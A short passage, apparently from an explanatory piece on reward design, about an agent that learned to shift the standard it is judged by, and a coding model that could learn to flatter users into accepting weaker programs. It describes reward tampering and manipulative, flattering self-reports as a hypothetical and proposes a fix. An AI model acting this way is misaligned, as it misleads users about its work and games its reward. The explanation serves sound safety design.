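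The agent found this behaviour by trial and error. It needed only a reward that depended on the standard it held at the end, and a chance to affect that standard along the way. A coding model could learn a similar habit if its reward depended on users agreeing that a program was good enough after reading the model's own description of it. Flattering descriptions would lower the users' standard, and training would reinforce them whether or not the model intended this. Developers can remove that incentive by having users set the standard before they see the description, and then scoring the program against it.
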